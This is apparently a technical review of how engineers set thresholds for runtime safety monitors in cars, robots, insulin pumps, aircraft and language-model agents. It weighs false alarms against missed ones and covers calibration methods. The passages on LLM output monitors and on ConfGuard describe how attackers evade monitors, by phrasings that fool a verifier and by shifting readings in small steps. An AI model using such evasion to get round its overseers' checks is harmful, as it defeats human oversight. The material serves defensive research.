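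This makes the shield less permissive, and *AutoAgent0* (2026), which describes a shield for self-driving cars, gives an indication of how much. It reports a test of a simpler shield that brakes when a car breaks the safe-distance rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, with the parameters fixed at a response time of 1 second, guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s² for the car in front. On 160 simulated routes, the number completed without a collision, a traffic violation or a timeout fell from 102 to 89 with this shield. A score that combines progress with penalties for infractions rose slightly, from 66.7 to 69.5, so the rule probably made some bad runs less bad while stopping other runs from finishing. The experiment was not a strict test of the rule, because the shield braked only if braking also scored better than the original plan.

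Worst-case bounds still require someone to decide how bad the worst case is. If the bound has to cover black ice, a car may have to drive very slowly. In the river example, no shield existed once the assumed current was strong enough.

### When both errors are costly

If false alarms cost nothing, engineers could choose very cautious values and stop there. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that a monitor for a self-driving car needs three properties, and that a conventional one can have only two of them:

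- It should be verifiable, meaning simple enough for proof or exhaustive testing.
- It should be tolerant, meaning that it intervenes only when the proposed action is a real risk. Emergency braking on an empty motorway is dangerous in itself.
- It should be sensitive, meaning that it keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions. Merely softening a collision that it could have prevented is not enough.

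A monitor can have any two of the three properties of being verifiable, sensitive and tolerant. A monitor that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. A monitor that uses the car's full perception system can be tolerant and sensitive, but that system is too complex to verify.

To detect real obstacles, avoid needless braking and be easy to verify, a monitor would need simple code that can tell obstacles from harmless readings. Jackson and colleagues use snow, which reflects the beams of a laser scanner, as an example of why this is difficult. A monitor with no snow filter brakes for snowflakes, while one with a crude filter misses some real obstacles. A good filter is complex, which makes the monitor hard to verify. Tuning the crude filter to miss fewer obstacles makes the monitor brake for snow more often, and tuning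 it to brake less for snow makes it miss more obstacles.

This argument is plausible but not conclusive, and it is stronger when the scene is harder to interpret. Nesti and colleagues tested a rover in an indoor corridor, where a laser scanner and three distance zones were enough. The conflict is much harder to avoid on a snowy road.

Jackson and colleagues propose letting the complex controller filter the laser readings and select some as evidence that the road is clear. The sensor signs each reading so that the controller cannot fabricate one. The monitor then checks that every selected reading is at least the stopping distance away, that the readings extend to the edges of the lane, and that the gaps between them are small. The monitor needed 32 lines of code, while the controller and its libraries needed 2,162. In tests on a one-tenth-scale model car, the monitor accepted the evidence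 when confetti fell in front of the scanner. It rejected the evidence when the researchers made the controller wrongly filter out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches.

The largest permitted gap is still a parameter, and an obstacle narrower or shorter than the gap can go unnoticed. Jackson and colleagues accept that such thresholds are somewhat arbitrary but consider them unavoidable. The sensor limits how small the gap can be, because tuning cannot bring a scanner's rows closer together. Rows 2 degrees apart are 1.75 metres apart at a distance of 50 metres.

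For robot arms, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms a monitor can raise before it wastes more time than it saves, when its only response is to stop and start the task again. If 10 of 100 attempts would fail, and each failure would waste half as much time as a reset, a detector that stopped all ten immediately would save the time of 5 resets. If each false alarm takes as long as 1.6 resets, counting the extra attempt, three false alarms among the 90 good attempts would use up almost all of that saving. In the experiments, even a detector that recognised every failure at once could raise false alarms on only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before it wasted more time than it saved. One real monitor, tuned to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, wasted more time than having no monitor.

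These limits are so low because a reset is disruptive. False alarms do less harm when the response is milder, as Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *ProbGuard* with a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. Their monitor estimates the probability that the robot will stay safe and intervenes when the estimate falls below a threshold. It can stop the robot or warn the language model, which can then change its plan.

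| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the model at a threshold of 0.9 let the robot complete almost as many tasks as stopping it at 0.3, with half as many unsafe runs. But at the same threshold, warnings led to more than five times as many unsafe runs as stopping did, because the model did not always respond well. A milder response makes false alarms less disruptive but also makes correct ones less effective. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a current one might respond better to the warnings.

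Engineers can also set a separate threshold for each response. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor that looks for software-writing agents stuck in loops. At a high threshold, it raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a lower one, it caught 85.2%, but about one alarm in seven was false. The paper recommends the high threshold for resetting the agent automatically and the lower one for alerting a person. Using both would be sensible, but engineers would then have to tune two thresholds instead of one.

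Sometimes the threshold hardly matters. *NEXUS* (2026) combines a risk score with fixed rules about what an agent's commands may contain. The share of unsafe plans caught and the share of safe plans blocked were the same at every threshold tested, because the fixed rules caught the unsafe plans whatever their score. The thresholds affected only the kind of intervention. The paper cautions that thresholds could matter again if more plans had medium risk.

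### Measuring the parts or tuning the whole

The trigger distance for the braking car depends on the braking rate and the delay. Engineers can measure both on a test track without installing the monitor, then calculate the distance. They need experiments, but they do not need to try out trigger distances to see which works best. This weakens the fourth premise for any property with a known formula connecting the parameter to the hazard.

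The premise is strongest for perception monitors, which usually have no such formula. Nobody can calculate from first principles how low a network's confidence must fall before a car is likely to hit someone, so engineers have to estimate that threshold from data.

Even without a formula, engineers can learn some things after deployment. The shields that Feng and colleagues built tighten their bounds during operation. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that tests whether an existing safety condition still holds. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that defines a boundary between safe and unsafe states that the system's motion cannot cross. A certificate learned from data may be wrong, so the monitor accumulates evidence against it at each step and raises an alarm when there is enough. If the certificate is valid,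 the probability of any alarm during a run is at most α, no matter how many times the monitor checks. Someone still has to choose α, because no experiment can determine how many false alarms are acceptable.

In simulation, researchers can check whether a shield's alarm was false by returning to the same moment and trying each response. They can't do this on the road, because once a shield brakes a real car, nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used this method in 128,340 simulated continuations, though their results are only as reliable as the simulator.

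### Six thresholds on 34 simulated routes

The shield in *AutoAgent0* checks the paths that a driving network proposes for the next four seconds. A program scores each path from 0 to 1 and rejects any below a threshold. If it rejects them all, a language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or steering round an obstacle, and the program checks that too. If that fails, the car brakes.

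The score is

(5T + 5P + 2L)/12.

T is 1 if the path passes a check on the time to a possible collision, and 0 otherwise. P measures progress along the route from 0 to 1. L is 1 if the path ends close enough to the centre of a lane, and 0 otherwise. Some dangers set the whole score to zero, including an imminent collision, a failed time check that involves a pedestrian, and a path that ends off the road.

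The researchers chose a threshold of 0.43. If two of the three terms are zero, the score is at most 5/12, or about 0.417, so a threshold of 0.43 rejects every such path. They then tried six thresholds on 34 routes drawn from a set of 200. They report collisions per route and percentages, but all of these figures correspond to whole numbers out of 34, which suggests that they drove each route once per threshold. The counts are:

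| Threshold | Collisions | Timeouts | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 29 |
| **0.43** | **2** | **2** | **30** |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 28 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 26 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 22 |

The chosen threshold, 0.43, has the most successful routes, but only one more than at 0.40 and two more than at 0.45. It also has fewer collisions than either, but the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. If 0.43 and 0.45 had the same true collision rate, and collisions occurred independently, seven collisions would split at least as unevenly as 2 and 5 about 45% of the time. For 0.43 and 0.40, the figure is 69%.

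There is also little reason to expect a real difference between 0.43 and 0.45. A path that stays in its lane but fails the time check because of another vehicle might lead to a collision, yet it can still pass if it is fast enough. It must cover at least 12.6 metres in four seconds to pass at 0.43, and at least 13.6 metres to pass at 0.45. Such a small increase in strictness seems unlikely to more than double the number of collisions.

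The results on all 200 routes support the same conclusion. With the same driving network and a threshold of 0.43, the car had 0.145 collisions per route. That is about two and a half times its rate of 0.059 in the smaller test of 34 routes, and almost exactly the rate for a threshold of 0.45 in that test. The 34 routes may have been easier than average, but the low rate could also have been chance. A car with a true rate of 0.145 would have two or fewer collisions on 34 routes about 13% of the time, and picking the best of several thresholds makes it more likely that the chosen one did well by chance.

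The researchers would have needed roughly 200 routes per threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 2 collisions versus 5. They say only that the results support 0.43 on these routes and do not show that it is the best value elsewhere.

The experiment does provide good evidence about the extremes. Timeouts rose from 2 to 12 between thresholds of 0.43 and 0.84, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time if the runs were independent. Collisions fell from 6 at the lowest threshold to none at the highest. A middle value is therefore reasonable, because the car gets stuck with a very strict shield and crashes with a very lax one.

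The threshold is also only one of more than a dozen parameters in the program. Others include the weights 5, 5 and 2, the number of seconds to look ahead for each type of collision, and the assumed speed of a pedestrian. Testing every combination of six values for each of ten parameters would take about 60 million tests, so engineers who tune by experiment still have to set most of the parameters another way.

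### A threshold in mixed units and a threshold on probability

Sun and colleagues ran a larger experiment. Their shield calculates the robustness value of the planned path, which measures how close the path comes to breaking the law, and changes the path if the value is below a threshold. They tried 13 thresholds at three simulated junctions, with 100 runs for each combination. Baidu's open-source self-driving system, Apollo, drove the car. The table shows how many runs obeyed the traffic light rules at six of the thresholds.

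| Threshold | Double-lined junction | Single-direction junction | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| 0.0 | 73 | 26 | 41 |
| 0.2 | 85 | 85 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 98 | 91 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 96 | 42 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 35 | 43 |
| 1.2 | 81 | 24 | 39 |

The best threshold depends on the junction, as the second premise predicts. At the T-junction, however, the shield made little difference at any threshold, and a gap as large as the one between 45 and 55 compliant runs would arise by chance about one time in six. The sudden changes at the single-direction junction are much clearer. Compliance rose from 24 runs to 85 between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, and fell from 96 to 35 between 0.9 and 1.0.

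An engineer who picked the highest-scoring value at the first two junctions would choose 0.9, right next to the drop. A value around 0.6 performed almost as well at those junctions and better at the T-junction, and it leaves more room for error. Experiments of this size show where a system fails more reliably than they identify the exact best value.

Sun and colleagues explain the drop at 1.0 by noting that many lawful paths have a robustness of exactly 1, so a threshold of 1 or more makes the shield change paths that need no change. Wang, Wei and colleagues identify a deeper problem. Robustness values mix units, so a threshold of 0.4 can mean 0.4 metres in one situation and 0.4 metres per second in another. A threshold of 0.4 also gives no early warning for a signal that can only be 1 or 0, because the value falls straight from 1 to 0. Two of the researchers behind ProbGuard had also worked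 on REDriver, so this is partly criticism of their own earlier work.

ProbGuard replaces the mixed units with a probability. Its designers choose a few true-or-false statements about the situation, such as "the light ahead is red" and "the car has stopped". Each combination of true and false values is a state. A program counts how often the system moves from one state to another in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. This produces a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

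Suppose a car is close behind another, and at each step it has a 90% chance of staying there, an 8% chance of dropping back to safety and a 2% chance of colliding. It eventually leaves that position, and 8 out of 10 departures are safe, so the probability of staying safe is 80%. A monitor with a threshold of 90% would intervene, while one with a threshold of 30% would not.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested the ProbGuard monitor on Apollo in seven scenarios that led to violations and compared its warning times, in seconds, with REDriver's. They also ran ProbGuard on recordings from six scenarios in which the car stayed safe, and counted false alarms.

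| Rule that the car broke | ProbGuard, 0.3 | ProbGuard, 0.5 | ProbGuard, 0.7 | REDriver, 0.4 | REDriver, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 15.84 |
| Red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 3.30 |
| No collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 3.53 |
| Red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 4.08 | 8.04 |
| No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
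| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| **False alarms in safe runs** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** | Not reported | Not reported |

Wang, Wei and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.3 because it caused no false alarms. They also report that the monitor detected every violation in advance, but at this threshold three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The shortest warning, 0.01 seconds ahead, is useless because the monitor takes about a tenth of a second to compute its estimate. A warning that comes too late is a missed alarm, so this threshold avoids false alarms partly by missing violations.

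The table also doesn't show whether ProbGuard or REDriver is better, because it lacks false alarm rates for both systems on the same safe runs. At a threshold of 1.2, REDriver gave at least as much warning as ProbGuard at 0.3 in five of the seven scenarios, but REDriver intervened far too often at that setting in its own tests.

A probability is easier to interpret than a mixture of metres and metres per second, but an operator could not set the threshold just by deciding how much risk to accept, because the monitor's estimates were inaccurate. A threshold of 0.3 lets the car continue until the estimated chance of a violation exceeds 70%, which no operator would accept if the estimate were accurate. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raised false alarms in most of the runs that stayed safe, which means it put the chance of a violation above 50% in those runs. One likely reason is that the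 chains came from scenarios designed to provoke violations, which would make ordinary driving look more dangerous than it is.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also built each chain from only 30 runs per scenario. By their analysis, they needed between 185 and 1,016 to keep the error in the estimated probability within 0.1 at 95% confidence. They say they wanted to test whether the monitor was useful with little data, not to certify it. With estimates this rough, the threshold is a setting to tune, much like REDriver's, and different values suited the household robot.

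### Tuning and validation

Tuning picks a parameter value, and validation then shows on fresh cases that the system is safe enough with that value. The two need separate runs, because a value chosen for doing well on certain runs will tend to look better on them than it really is.

Wang, Wei and colleagues measured ProbGuard's false alarm rate of 0% on the same safe recordings they used to choose the threshold. If they had one recording for each of the six scenarios, six runs without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate as high as 39%, even if they had not used those runs to choose the threshold.

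*AutoAgent0* separates tuning from testing more clearly for one of the rival monitors than for its own. The researchers used 40 routes to choose that monitor's threshold and compared all the methods on the other 160. They do not say whether the 34 routes from their own threshold test were among the 40. Any overlap between tuning and test routes probably matters little for the main result, because their shield raised the success rate on the full set from 63% to 83%, far more than the differences between neighbouring thresholds. Such overlap matters more for claims about the remaining collision rate.

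Validation usually needs far more data than tuning. Engineers can quickly tell which of two thresholds is better if the difference is large, but to validate a threshold they have to show that a rare event is rare enough. The strictest threshold in the test of 34 routes led to no collisions, but at 95% confidence the collision rate could still be as high as 8% of routes. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, the car would have to complete about 3,000 routes without a collision. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a lower fatality rate than human drivers.

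Calculated parameters still need validation. A trigger distance calculated from measured braking could be wrong because someone entered the wrong unit or forgot the delay between measurements. But engineers can check the calculation and each measurement separately, so tests of the whole car are not their only evidence.

Engineers can collect new cases at little risk by running a monitor in shadow mode, where it records when it would have intervened but does not act. They can then identify many false alarms by checking whether the system stayed safe without help, but they cannot tell whether an intervention would have worked.

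Jackson and colleagues also point out that a change to the software invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier driving. Engineers who retrain a network therefore have to revalidate a tuned confidence threshold, but they would not have to repeat the proof behind a Simplex switching condition if the machine and its fallback controller stayed the same.

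## Setting thresholds from data

Engineers can compute a threshold from recorded or simulated runs instead of tuning it by hand. The meaning of the threshold depends on the method used to compute it, and only some methods limit how often the monitor will be wrong.

### Mining parameters from simulated runs

Parameter mining starts with an STL formula in which some numbers are blank. A program then searches simulated runs for the values at which the formula only just holds. Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015), in *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a simulated car with an automatic gearbox as an example. An engineer might want to know for which limits θ₁ and θ₂ the car satisfies

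(always speed < θ₁) or (always engine speed < θ₂).

The program picks candidate values for the blanks and a pattern of throttle positions for a 30-second drive. It simulates the drive and calculates the formula's robustness value. It then uses the result to choose the next values and throttle pattern, moving towards drives that break the formula. It stops after a fixed number of tests, or when the values no longer improve.

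With one blank, the answer is a single number that separates the values known to fail from the rest. With two, it is a trade-off curve, because the engineer can tighten one limit only by loosening the other. Suppose the search has found three extreme drives. The first reached 90 km/h and 5,000 engine revolutions per minute (rpm), the second 110 km/h and 4,500 rpm, and the third 130 km/h and 3,800 rpm. A drive breaks the formula if it reaches both limits, which leaves these combinations:

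| Speed limit θ₁ (km/h) | Engine-speed limit θ₂ (rpm) |
|---|---|
| Up to 90 | Above 5,000 |
| Above 90, up to 110 | Above 4,500 |
| Above 110, up to 130 | Above 3,800 |
| Above 130 | Any value |

On a graph, the boundary is a descending staircase. Every point below it fails, because the program has found a drive that proves it. The program has not yet found such a drive for the points above it, but a longer search might find one for some of them. Hoxha and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether a value holds for systems of this kind.

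Like rules inferred from recorded runs, mined values describe what the system does, which need not be safe. If a driving controller regularly follows other cars at a half-second gap, mining the formula "always (gap ≥ θ)" gives a θ of about 0.5, and a monitor with that threshold would accept the tailgating. Hoxha and colleagues recommend mining for exploring a design whose requirements are still vague, or for correcting the guarantees of a design that nobody can change. For a monitor, the mined boundary is most useful for anticipating false alarms, since any stricter threshold will trip in at least one run that the simulator can produce.

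### Learning thresholds for an insulin pump

To learn what is dangerous, a program also needs data on which runs ended in harm. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues use such data in *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems* to set thresholds for an artificial pancreas, in which a controller reads a patient's blood glucose and sets how much insulin a pump delivers.

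The form of each rule comes from a hazard analysis. A rule links a situation and a command to a hazard, such as "if glucose is below β₁ and falling faster than β₂, increasing insulin will lead to dangerously low glucose within time T." Experts define the hazards and choose the relevant quantities. A program can then list the combinations of situation and command, and simulation can help find the dangerous ones. The thresholds β₁ and β₂ stay blank until this analysis is done.

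To fill them in, Zhou and colleagues simulate the controller and the patient's body reacting to each other, with and without injected faults. They then use an optimisation program to search for the thresholds that best predict the hazards. In a second version, they train a neural network to make the prediction, penalising outputs that conflict with the rules. In both versions, the monitor acts as a shield, blocking unsafe commands before they reach the pump. It often has time to do this because a series of bad insulin commands may have to continue for about 30 minutes before it causes harm.

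The researchers built monitors for two artificial pancreas systems and a self-driving system, and compared them with three types of baseline monitor: those that apply general guidelines, those that predict the system's behaviour from a model, and those that rely on machine learning alone. They report F1 scores up to 4.7 times a baseline's, with fewer false and missed alarms in most scenarios. The 4.7 ratio is so high mainly because the baseline in that comparison performed poorly. An F1 score cannot exceed 1, so that baseline scored at most about 0.21.

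The learned thresholds also depend on a judgement about what counts as a hazard. The pancreas controller aims for 120 to 150 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood, and the driving controller for a gap of 2 to 4 seconds. Zhou and colleagues drew the safe region small and the hazardous region large so that the monitor would not miss unsafe commands. Even the thresholds that best fit the recorded faults have no guaranteed limit on their error rate for new faults.

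### Calibrating a threshold to a stated error rate

Conformal calibration provides such a limit. Suppose a monitor computes a safety score at every step, with low scores meaning danger. Engineers collect 99 runs that ended unsafely and record the lowest score in each before the harm occurred. They set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these scores, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current score is at or below it.

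If a new unsafe run is comparable to the old ones, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the run only if that score falls in one of the five places above the threshold, so the probability of a missed alarm is at most 5%. A scoring method that separates safe runs from unsafe ones poorly leads to a high threshold and many false alarms, but the 5% limit still holds.

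Even if the engineers set the threshold at the highest score from 10 unsafe runs, a new unsafe run would have a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher. With 10 runs, then, no bound below 9.1% is possible unless the monitor always raises an alarm. In general, n runs allow a bound no lower than 1/(n + 1), so a bound of 5% requires at least 19 unsafe runs, 1% requires 99 and 0.1% requires 999. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, 2021) points out that collecting them can be very expensive.

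The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have collected, and the threshold from their one set may do better or worse. Assuming no tied scores, about 44% of such sets give a threshold whose true rate of missed alarms is above 5%, and about 9% give one whose rate is above 8%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%, the engineers would have to use the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th and accept more false alarms. This confidence also requires at least 59 unsafe runs, rather than 19.

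*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) has the same issue in its tests on a simulated F-16 fighter and a simulated self-driving car. The guarantee strictly requires a fresh calibration set for every test run, but the researchers used one set throughout, arguing that a large enough set makes resampling unnecessary.

### When new runs differ from the old

The ranking argument assumes that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. A change in the weather, the software or the patient can break this assumption. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, prove a bound that allows for such changes. For their method, the probability of a missed alarm is at most

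chosen risk + 1/(recorded faults + 1) + distance between old and new runs.

The distance is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and under the new ones. With a chosen risk of 4%, 99 recorded faults and a distance of 10%, the bound is 4 + 1 + 10 = 15%. But Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound the distance tightly without further assumptions, so engineers usually don't know how much the guarantee weakens under new conditions.

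The researchers tested the calibration on a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera. They had trained its perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and the network made large errors in heavy weather. The monitor scored each camera image by how badly a second network rebuilt it, since poor reconstruction is a common sign of unfamiliar input. When the monitor raised an alarm, the aircraft braked to a stop. The researchers calibrated the threshold on 100 runs in varied weather and times of day, then tested it on 900 more.

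The rate of missed alarms stayed within the bound at every setting, with almost no false alarms even at a bound as low as 5%. At a bound of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of those that stopped would otherwise have failed. So 100 runs were enough to make the network usable in weather it had not been trained for. But the old and new runs came from the same mix of conditions, so the distance between them was zero by design. The experiment does not show how the threshold would perform in weather missing from the calibration runs.

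### Calibrated alarms for language models

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrate a monitor that checks text while a language model is still writing it. (Mona Schirmer is not the Schirmer who works on aviation monitors.) After each step, a second model called a verifier estimates the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold. Engineers can calibrate the threshold to limit either false alarms or missed alarms, but the limit on one determines how many of the other they get.

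In one test, language models solved mathematics problems step by step, and a wrong solution counted as unsafe. The calibrated threshold kept false alarms within the researchers' limit and flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. A more elaborate method, which trains a separate statistical model for each step, caught a similar number or somewhat more, but much later. When the researchers limited missed alarms instead, strict limits caused high false-alarm rates.

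How much a monitor catches at a given false alarm rate depends on the score it thresholds. At a false alarm rate of around 30%, a monitor that used the verifier caught over 90% of the wrong solutions from one small model. A monitor that needed less compute and used the model's own confidence in its words caught about half of them.

The same was true of monitors for harmful text. On one dataset, a verifier trained for the task caught nearly all the harmful outputs. On another, where people had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard caught fewer than 80%. False alarms stayed within the limit on both, so a team that checked only the calibrated error rate would have missed the difference in how much harmful text the monitors caught.

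Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor also inherits the verifier's vulnerability to deliberate attack. Someone who learns which phrasings fool the verifier will produce conversations unlike the calibration data, and the guarantee does not cover those.

### Evidence that accumulates during a run

Conformal calibration needs recorded runs, but a monitor can instead gather evidence while the system operates. If it runs a new test at every step, the chance of a false alarm builds up over the run, just as risk does under a shield that limits risk separately at each step. Anytime-valid methods instead keep a running score of the evidence, which the monitor can check at every step without raising the overall chance of a false alarm.

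*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) gives the example of a robot that sometimes ends up closer to an obstacle than its model predicted. Its designers want evidence that this happens in fewer than 10% of steps. They start an evidence score at 1 and multiply it by 1.05 after each step without such a surprise and by 0.55 after each step with one. If surprises occurred 10% of the time, the score would stay the same on average, since 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, and the probability of it ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. A score of 20 is therefore good evidence that surprises are rarer. The score reaches 20 after 62 steps without a surprise, or after 75 steps if there is one surprise along the way.

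Trakas and colleagues use such scores to reduce a robot's safety margin during operation, much as the shields of Feng and colleagues tighten their bounds. Their method needs no recorded calibration runs, but the robot must start with a margin already known to be safe. The method must also allow for the risk rising after a smaller margin has passed its test.

The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* applies the same principle. For a system with random disturbances, a barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions. It is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. If B is 0.02 at the start, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 2%. The monitor tests the third condition by treating rises in B as evidence against it.

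The researchers tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm with a learned controller. They introduced faults such as rotating the arm's movement commands or pushing its hand sideways. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When an alarm locked the arm in place, that number fell to 19, using a setting that makes early alarms easier to trigger but loosens the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run. With the 10% limit, the number was 40. Some faults drove the arm out of the workspace within 40 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm.

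An alarm from this monitor means that the certificate is in doubt, not necessarily that harm is near. In another test, the researchers disturbed a simulated system enough to invalidate its certificate. The monitor raised alarms in 47% of runs, but none of the runs became unsafe, even without intervention. All those alarms were false as predictions of harm. The limit on false alarms did not apply, because it covers only systems whose certificate is valid.

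### When one false alarm leads to another

Calibration can also go wrong when a monitor's decisions affect its later scores. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, found this problem in a monitor for language-model agents that schedule maintenance. The agents rely on a program that uses a machine's sensor readings to predict how many operating cycles the machine has left. An attacker could alter the readings to make a healthy machine look worn out, or a failing one look healthy.

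The monitor compares each new prediction of a machine's remaining life with the last few it accepted. Remaining life should never rise, and it should fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. If a prediction departs from this pattern by more than a threshold, the monitor passes the decision to a person.

The researchers first set the threshold so that about 5% of individual predictions would exceed it when there was no attack. With a history of five predictions, the monitor flagged 14.0% on simulated aircraft engines. The calculation had assumed that the history included every earlier prediction, but in operation the monitor leaves out those it rejects. It then compares the next prediction with older values and may reject that one too, so one false alarm can lead to a series of them.

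To correct this, Arunkumar and colleagues ran the complete monitor on whole engine recordings, measured the share of predictions it flagged in each, and widened the threshold until the average share met the target. The table gives the share of predictions flagged when there was no attack.

| Predictions in the history | Calibrated on single predictions | Calibrated on whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
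| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The version with 30 predictions met the target without any correction, and the researchers adopted it for most of their tests.

Where the correction widens the threshold, it also lets more attacks through. In simulated fleets run until the machines failed, the correction cut the share of flagged predictions from 9.8% to 3.3%. But the share of moments at which an attacker could trigger needless maintenance on a healthy machine without raising an alarm rose from 7.6% to 12.3%.

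The 5% target is an average over machines, so some machines exceed it. With a history of five, one engine in ten still had at least 8.4% of its predictions flagged after the correction. The method also needs at least 19 recorded machines for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. With 50 machines, the only threshold that meets the 1% target never triggers. When calibrating for missed alarms instead, too little data forces the monitor to raise an alarm every time.

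No threshold stopped an attacker who altered the readings in small steps. The monitor accepted each step and added it to the history, which gradually shifted the standard it used to judge the next step. Even with 30 predictions in the history, this attacker could cause needless maintenance at 63.8% of the moments when a machine was healthy.

### What calibration leaves to the engineer

Calibration lets engineers calculate a threshold instead of searching for a good one. They still have to supply a score, a set of labelled runs and a target error rate.

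An operator can make more sense of the probability that a system will break its safety requirement than of how badly a network rebuilt an image. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn a probabilistic model of a system from simulated runs, with a range for each uncertain probability. Their monitor reports the highest probability, given these ranges, that the system will break its safety requirement within a set number of steps. Someone still has to decide how many steps to look ahead and what probability should trigger an alarm.

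Labels are harder to check, because calibration works equally well with bad ones. For the taxiing aircraft, Sinha and colleagues counted the camera network as faulty when its estimate was wrong by more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in position. A larger tolerance would have forced the controller to drive more cautiously, and a smaller one would have stopped the aircraft more often. If someone had typed 13 metres instead of 1.3, the monitor could still have met its target for missed alarms, even though the aircraft may stray only 6 metres from the runway centreline.

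The acceptable error rate depends on costs that are not in the calibration data. Arunkumar and colleagues assume that each needless referral to a maintenance planner takes half an hour and costs $45. With a history of five predictions, raising the false-alarm target from 5% to 20% increased the cost of needless referrals from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision and lowered the patient attacker's success rate on healthy machines from 86.8% to 77.5%. Whether this reduction justifies the added cost depends on how often attacks happen and how much a needless overhaul costs.

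The rarity of danger also matters. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is heading for harm, and engineers have calibrated a monitor to a 5% false alarm rate and a 5% missed alarm rate. In 1,000 runs, it will raise about 50 false alarms and one correct one. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make false and correct alarms about equally common. That would take at least 999 recorded safe runs, and the monitor would miss more of the dangerous runs unless the engineers also found a better score.

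## How aircraft and cars in service got their monitor parameters

Calibrating a monitor requires recorded runs, including some that ended in harm, but fighter aircraft, airliners and cars provide few harmful runs. Engineers therefore set the parameters of their monitors using flight tests, simulated encounters and judgement, and some of their assumptions later proved wrong in service.

### The F-16's last-moment recovery

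Flying a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious, accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is a shield against this. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now and compares that path with a stored terrain map. The system activates when the predicted path touches the terrain, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the US Air Force tested it. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g) until it is clear of the terrain.

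Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had carried six of them without any change in its accident rate. Unconscious pilots could not respond, and early warnings annoyed conscious ones. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reported that pilots learned to ignore the warnings or switched the systems off. At that time, only one criterion existed for telling a valid warning from a nuisance.

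The developers therefore measured when an intervention becomes a nuisance. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Burns reports that pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds, so the team set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

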